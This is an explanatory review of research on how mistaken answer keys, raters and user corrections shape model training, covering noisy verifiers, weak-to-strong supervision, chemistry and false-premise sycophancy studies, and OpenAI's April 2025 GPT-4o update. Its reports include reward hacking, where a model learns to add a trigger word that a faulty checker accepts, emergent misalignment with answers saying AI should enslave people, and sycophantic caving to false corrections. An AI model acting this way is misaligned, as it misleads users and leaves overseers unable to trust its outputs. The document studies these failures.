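The harm from a wrong answer key also depends on which wrong answer it contains. Gupta and Joshi's survey describes a study that trained a model using its own majority answers as the key. Only 37% of those answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were, because most of the model's other answers were also wrong and didn't match the key. A key that wrongly lists Philadelphia still correctly marks Pittsburgh wrong. It does the most harm when the model already tends to answer Philadelphia.

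### Training on people's real mistakes

Zhu and Kang also ran one of the few experiments that used naturally occurring errors. They used BIRD, a dataset of questions about databases, each paired with a query meant to find the answer. The people who wrote the queries made many mistakes, partly because the questions were ambiguous. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples and corrected 372 (62%). One researcher proposed each correction and a second checked it.

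They trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected versions. Accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower after training on the original version. The test questions came from a separate part of BIRD that another organisation had already corrected. A method designed to compensate for noisy rewards didn't reliably help, and in the mathematics experiment it had failed even when the researchers supplied the true error rate. The method assumes that mistakes are equally likely on every question, but people usually make more mistakes on some questions than on others.

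Of these experiments, this is probably the closest to the situation of a developer with sincere but mistaken overseers. But an error rate of 62% is very high, so the loss would probably be smaller in a better dataset. The test also can't show whether the models picked up the annotators' particular misunderstandings or just learned less from examples that made no sense. Comparing the models' wrong queries with the annotators' would help answer that.

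### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Systematic errors can be much worse than random ones if the model can produce whatever the checker wrongly accepts. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker approved wrong answers to arithmetic problems whenever they contained a trigger word. When the word was "python", the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker made no such mistake. When the answer had to open with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When a trigger won approval only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it.

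The model had learned to say what the judge accepted, and the researchers could tell because they still had the correct answers. A human rater might similarly approve any answer about Pennsylvania that mentions Independence Hall.

To prevent the collapse, the researchers had to replace the faulty checker with a reliable one every second training step, and even then the model kept using the word. Errors that the model can't trigger do much less harm. In another study, some programming tests wrongly accepted certain programs, which inflated rewards during training but didn't lower accuracy on new problems.

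A judge's mistakes can also become more common as training goes on. In a medical experiment in the survey, an AI judge checked answers against a list of criteria. When the judge was weak, 39% of the criteria it newly marked as met were wrongly marked at first, rising to 65% later. There was no such trend with a strong judge. A developer who measured the weak judge's accuracy before training would have overestimated how accurate it would be later.

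A developer can't detect the problem from the rewards, because they rise whether the model is improving or producing more errors that the judge accepts. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that what a developer observes during training is in general not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers, or to guarantee fewer of them without also losing correct answers. Their method adds audits, in which someone establishes whether each answer in a sample is correct. In their experiments, auditing only some answers reduced the accepted errors and increased the correct answers.

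### Choosing between two wrong answers

Raters often have to choose between two wrong answers. In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn anything useful from such choices. In one task, the model had to find the shortest route through a network. If the correct length is 5, an answer of 8 is less wrong than 11.

The researchers collected answers to four kinds of question and removed the correct ones. They had language models decide which of two wrong answers was better, then trained Llama3-8B on about 4,000 of these preferences. In the best cases, the remaining wrong answers became 9.0% less wrong and 7.0% of the answers became correct. The model's confidence also matched its accuracy better.

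The model improved even though the preferences were often mistaken. The most accurate method of choosing, which used GPT-4o, agreed with the researchers' measure of wrongness only 70.9% of the time. But these gains are the largest the researchers found, and each task had only about 40 to 60 test questions. A typical gain could therefore be much smaller.

The method works when some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others. A biography with two mistakes is better than one with ten, and learning the difference can move a model towards writing one with none. But learning to prefer Philadelphia to Pittsburgh as the capital of Pennsylvania doesn't lead a model to Harrisburg. The preferences also came from models rather than people, and people who are sure of a false answer might rank the alternatives by how close they are to that answer.

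### Strong models with weaker supervisors

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied a more general version of the problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small model on a task, then used its answers, including its mistakes, as labels for training a much stronger one. The strong model was consistently more accurate than the small one, so it had not simply copied the small model's answers.

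Researchers trained a strong model on a weak model's labels and measured how much of the gap it closed between the weak model's accuracy and the accuracy it would reach with correct labels. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong one would reach 80% if it trained on correct labels. A strong model that reaches 70% after training on the weak model's labels has closed half of the gap. When a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half of the gap. It closed nearly 80% of the gap when the researchers also encouraged it to stay confident in its own answers where they differed from the labels.

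The strong model ignored many of its supervisor's mistakes, which the researchers could measure because they had the correct answers. Results were much worse when the task was to predict which chatbot answer people would prefer, which is the task most like RLHF.

Burns and colleagues point out that a strong model may find a weak model's mistakes hard to imitate because they are fairly haphazard. But human overseers' misconceptions appear all over the text that models learn from, so a strong model could find them very easy to predict and reproduce. Encouraging the model to trust its own answers would also backfire if it had learned the same misconception.

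*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) supports this concern. It found that the benefit depends on the two models knowing different things, and that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models get more capable.

### Wrong advice in one field and bad behaviour in others

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues found that training a model on bad answers in one narrow field can change how it behaves in general. They trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't warn the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including arguments that AI should enslave people.

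In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, meaning they showed harmful intentions or attitudes. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters.

In these cases the model learned something broader than a set of false facts. If it had learned only that a certain medicine is safe in large doses, its opinions about AI and humanity would not have changed. One plausible explanation is that the examples made it act like the kind of person who would knowingly give such advice. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) supports this explanation with the finding that patterns of activity associated with unpleasant characters became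 stronger inside the model.

A control experiment by Betley and colleagues is the best evidence that apparent intent matters. They used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user said it was for a computer security class, and the broad bad behaviour disappeared.

This makes the findings a poor guide to the effects of honest raters' mistakes. The researchers deliberately built datasets in which nearly every answer was harmful, and trained the models to copy those answers. Someone who sincerely believes that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania approves a wrong but harmless answer among many right ones. OpenAI also mixed correct and incorrect advice, and found that the broad effect appeared only once the share of incorrect answers reached between about 25% and 75%, depending on the subject. Training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed it.

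The risk may be greater in fields where raters are often wrong and errors are dangerous. If raters regularly approved overdoses, the resulting data could look much like the deliberately harmful medical advice, because the labels wouldn't show that the raters meant well. An experiment could test this by training one model on sincere medical misconceptions and another on equally false advice written to do harm, then asking both about unrelated subjects.

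## What happens when users wrongly correct an assistant

Ordinary users oversee AI models too, and developers usually don't know how much those users know. When a user replies "no, it's Philadelphia" to a correct answer, the model may accept the correction, which misleads one person. The developer may also keep the message, or the thumbs-down that came with it, and train the next version on it. That version can then repeat the mistake to people who would never have made it themselves.

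### A chemistry model that gave way too easily

Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, trained a small 8-billion-parameter model to predict the main product of a chemical reaction. They then replied to its answers in several ways, regardless of whether each answer was right. None of the replies contained chemistry. They repeated the test on 5,000 reactions after each of three training stages.

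When told it was wrong, the model abandoned 22% to 32% of its correct answers, depending on the stage. It abandoned only 3% to 6% after a neutral request to review its answer. When its answer was in fact wrong, telling it so led it to fix the answer only about 6% of the time. The table shows the results after the last stage.

| What the model received | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers repaired |
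|---|---|---|
| A neutral request to review | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| A hint that there may be an issue | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| A statement that it was wrong | 32.3% | 6.4% |
| A statement that an evaluator had marked it wrong | 30.1% | 5.8% |
| A statement that it was correct | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| The original question again, from scratch | 25.1% | 17.4% |

Asking the question again corrected nearly three times as many wrong answers as telling the model it was wrong, and turned fewer correct answers into wrong ones. A user who suspected this model of a mistake would have done better to start a new conversation than to object. Aneesh and colleagues conclude that the model responded to objections as instructions to change its answer rather than as evidence.

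The replies were equally likely after right and wrong answers, so an ideal model would have ignored them. But only 42% of this model's first answers were right, and an objection from a real user would often have been good evidence of a mistake. Suppose users object to 80% of the model's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. At the rates in the table, it would gain about 3.0 percentage points of accuracy by correcting wrong answers and lose 1.3 by abandoning right ones. If users objected to 30% of its right answers instead of 10%, it would lose 4.0 points and end up less accurate than if it had ignored them.

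The last training stage made the problem worse. Before it, the model lost 11% of its accuracy when told it was wrong, and afterwards it lost 22%. That stage used pairs in which one answer was verifiably right and the other wrong, so raters' preference for agreement can't explain the increase. Aneesh and colleagues suspect the problem arose because the training data rarely showed an answer being revised sensibly. Only 11% of the worked examples contained a phrase such as "wait" or "let me reconsider". They trained each version only once, so some of the difference between stages could be chance.

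This is a small specialist model, and the researchers didn't repeat the feedback test on their larger one, which got almost 80% of reactions right. We shouldn't expect the same percentages from a leading assistant.

### False statements in users' questions

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested larger models in a related situation, where the user's first message contains the mistake. The seven models included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which now have successors. The researchers turned multiple-choice exam questions into 2,685 false statements in five languages. In some prompts, the user asked whether a statement was true. In others, a student asked for search terms to study it or a professor asked for papers about it.

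When the user wanted search terms or papers, the models objected to the false statement in 65.3% of their replies. Most models objected more often when the prompt asked directly whether the statement was true, so they could often have recognised the mistake but didn't mention it. They also objected less to statements that the user attributed to a textbook than to those from a friend. This is partly reasonable because textbooks are more reliable than most friends, but users can misremember what a textbook said.

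Even when a model objected, readers often missed the objection, which took up two or three lines in replies that averaged about 47. In 29.4% of replies, and 60.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, the model also praised or confirmed the false statement. The researchers showed sample replies to 300 people who spoke English, German or Chinese, and asked them to rate the statements' accuracy before and after reading.

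English speakers rated the false statement inaccurate only 28.7% of the time after an indirect objection and 46.7% of the time after an explicit one. German speakers' ratings were similar. Unexpectedly, Chinese speakers changed their ratings reliably only after replies that combined agreement with an indirect objection. The participants were paid to pick search terms, so they may have cared less about the facts than a student facing an exam would. Even so, users can keep believing a false statement after a model correctly objects to it.

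These figures measure how models respond to a false premise, which is not quite the same as how they respond when a user disputes an answer they have given. A model that has just explained why Pennsylvania's capital is Harrisburg may be harder to persuade than one asked for a reading list about Philadelphia.

### When an objection should change the answer

Giving way is sometimes the right response. Suppose a model's answers are right 90% of the time, and users object to 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. By Bayes' rule,

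probability that the answer is right, given an objection = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.53

The objection lowers the probability that the model's answer is right from 90% to 53%, so the model should take it seriously. If users object to 30% of right answers, the probability falls only to 77%. The result depends heavily on how accurate the model was to begin with.

| How often the model is right | If users object to 10% of right answers | If users object to 30% of right answers |
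|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 60% |
| 90% | 53% | 77% |
| 99% | 93% | 97% |

Real users object much less often than this, but the result depends only on the ratio between how often they object to wrong answers and how often they object to right ones. If they object to 8% of wrong answers and 1% of right ones, the figure in the middle row is still 53%. The bottom row is more troubling for developers who learn from corrections, because if a model is right 99% of the time, most objections are mistaken even when users are eight times likelier to object to a wrong answer. As models improve, their remaining errors probably also become harder to spot, which would make an objection even weaker evidence of an error.

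A fall to 53% in the probability that the answer is right is a reason to check it, but not to adopt the user's alternative. The remaining 47% includes cases where the user's alternative is also wrong. If users who object to a wrong answer supply the right one half the time, the alternative has about a 24% chance of being correct. A model with a search tool can look the fact up, and one without can state its confidence and what evidence would change its answer.

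The rates also vary by subject. For example, people are rarely wrong about where they work. If users object to only 0.5% of a model's right answers about their own jobs, an answer they object to has about a 5% chance of being right, and the model should accept the correction immediately.

On misleading questions, an objection can be evidence that the answer is right. If 70% of users would object to Harrisburg and only 30% would object to Philadelphia, an objection raises the probability that the model's answer is correct from 90% to about 95%. To use this evidence, the model would have to identify the question as misleading. A general instruction to defer to users or to stand firm would be wrong for some subjects.

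### Why a test needs both kinds of correction

A developer will favour a stubborn model if they test only false corrections, and a compliant one if they test only true corrections. Suppose three models each give 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right. For each model, users correct 80 of the 100 wrong answers, but they also wrongly correct 90 of the right ones.

| Model | Right corrections refused | Wrong corrections accepted | Right answers at the end |
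|---|---|---|---|
| Never gives way | 80 | 0 | 900 |
| Always gives way | 0 | 90 | 890 |
| Checks, with some mistakes | 16 | 9 | 955 |

The model that checks is clearly the best, but it would come second on a test with only right corrections or only wrong ones. If users wrongly corrected 270 right answers instead of 90, the model that always gives way would end with 710 right answers. A developer therefore needs to know how common each kind of correction is and how the model responds to it.

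An assistant that refuses a valid correction can mislead users just as much as one that accepts a false correction. For example, Claude was wrong when it told a user that the Jacobian conjecture had no known counterexample. A test with only false corrections would have rewarded that kind of firmness.

*Pushback in a Haystack* found the same trade-off with a simple remedy, which was to begin each reply with "Wait a minute" and let the model continue. Models then objected to more false statements, but in some cases also to more true ones. The researchers could detect these mistaken objections only because the test included true statements.

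Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested the opposite case, in which the correction is right. They planted errors in answers to difficult questions and asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve them. It fixed about 86% with no feedback, 90% when told only that something was wrong, and 96% when told how to fix it. This suggests that Gemini can use a valid correction, but a model that accepted every correction would also do well on this test. To find out whether Gemini can tell valid corrections from false ones, a developer would also need to give it false corrections of correct answers.

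### Learning from users' complaints

Relatively few of the conversations developers can learn from contain feedback. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite a dataset in which only about 4% of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations had any. They interviewed 16 regular users and identified difficulty in verifying answers as one of four barriers to good feedback. Users who correct a fact have either checked it or feel sure enough not to, and developers usually can't tell which from the log.

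Researchers disagree about how useful this feedback is. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found it a noisy training signal. They took conversations in which a user seemed dissatisfied and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write a better answer, either given the user's complaint or given only the original request. They then trained two older 7-billion-parameter models, using about 20,000 of these answers in each run.

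Training models on answers that used the complaints helped on easy questions but hurt on hard ones. On MT-Bench, a test of 80 short two-part questions, these models did better in three of four comparisons and about the same in the fourth. On WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex, they did worse in all four, and in the worst case the score fell from 51.7 to 31.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess at unstated wishes may make a model follow clear instructions less closely.

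Some of the noise came from the software rather than the users. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback, and about four in ten of the messages it flagged weren't feedback, judged against their own labels on fully annotated conversations. Some users also praised a model for complying with a harmful request, so training on every positive comment would reward the wrong behaviour.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the feedback is useful and that AI judges hide the benefit. They had models revise 2,000 answers with planted errors and 1,000 that real users had complained about, both with and without feedback.

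| Errors and model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

They then looked at cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which revision was better, with ties allowed. It chose the fixed answer only 54.6% of the time for planted errors that Gemini 3 Flash had revised, and 80.9% of the time for Qwen's revisions. The researchers think a judge tends to miss errors that a model of similar ability can't fix without help, and judges by style instead.

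This is fairly convincing for planted errors, where the researchers knew what was wrong. On real complaints, the judge chose the "fixed" answer only 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen, but an answer counted as fixed if an AI model thought it did what the user had asked. If a user insisted that the answer was Philadelphia when it was really Harrisburg, a revision that said Philadelphia would count as fixed, and a judge that chose Harrisburg would be marked wrong.

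Human checks also gave less support to the results on real complaints. People's judgments of whether a revision had fixed the problem agreed well with the AI's on planted errors (0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but much less on real complaints (0.24).

Neither study measured how often users' factual corrections were false. Liu and colleagues recorded whether a user had offered a correction, but not whether it was true. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used planted errors, so the feedback on those was meant to be right. For the real complaints, they had an AI model remove feedback that shouldn't apply to everyone who asked the same question, such as a request for a vegan recipe. This filter may have removed some false corrections, but it mainly checked whether the feedback was personal.

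The studies also conflict less than their titles suggest. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefit to survive training, but they didn't train a model to test this. Their criticism of AI judges could explain why a reward model in Liu's study often preferred answers written without the complaint. It explains the WildBench results less directly, because that judge scored answers to new questions, where there was no particular fix to overlook.

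A developer could measure the unknown rate by having specialists check a random sample of disputed answers against the users' corrections, without telling them which version came from the user. Checking a second sample, of undisputed answers, would show how many errors users miss. The two samples would supply the figures assumed in the calculation above.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of user feedback going wrong in a deployed product involved flattery rather than facts. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April, the company had realised the model was too eager to please. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

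OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, it wrote in a longer account that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial by itself, including fresher data, better use of memory, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

OpenAI believes the changes in its April 2025 GPT-4o update, which included training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, together weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. It also thinks the clicks probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This is plausible, since training can amplify even a small preference for agreement. But OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't publish a test of the update without the clicks, so we can't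 tell how much of the problem they caused.

User feedback also influenced the decision to release the model. OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, though none of its release tests measured sycophancy, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Testing the model on users offered little protection against bias in users' clicks, because the testers probably shared the preferences that had helped shape the model.

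OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. It still considers clicks useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but the click doesn't record what. A user might press the button because they dislike the tone of a correct answer, or because they wrongly believe that the capital is Philadelphia.

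The episode is good evidence that feedback from users can help change a model's behaviour in ways its developer didn't intend. It is much weaker evidence about factual accuracy, because OpenAI didn't report whether the updated model made more factual errors or accepted mistaken corrections more often.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its public description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy before the update. *SpecEval* (2025) uses the update as an example of the gap between developers' published specifications and what their models do.

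The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the company's guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency require a model to tell the truth about its knowledge, actions and doubts. Supporting human agency means helping people understand things and make their own choices.

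When a user is mistaken about the capital of Pennsylvania, these values seem to favour telling the user that it is Harrisburg, explaining how sure the model is, and leaving the user free to disagree. This needn't conflict with faithfulness to the user's intent, because someone who asks for the capital presumably wants the real one. If the user is writing a story in which Philadelphia is the capital, the model should go along with it.

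The right response is harder to specify when the user may have information the model lacks. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers, and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A better example would be a user who confidently disputes a fact that may have changed since the model was trained, particularly if the model can't look it up.
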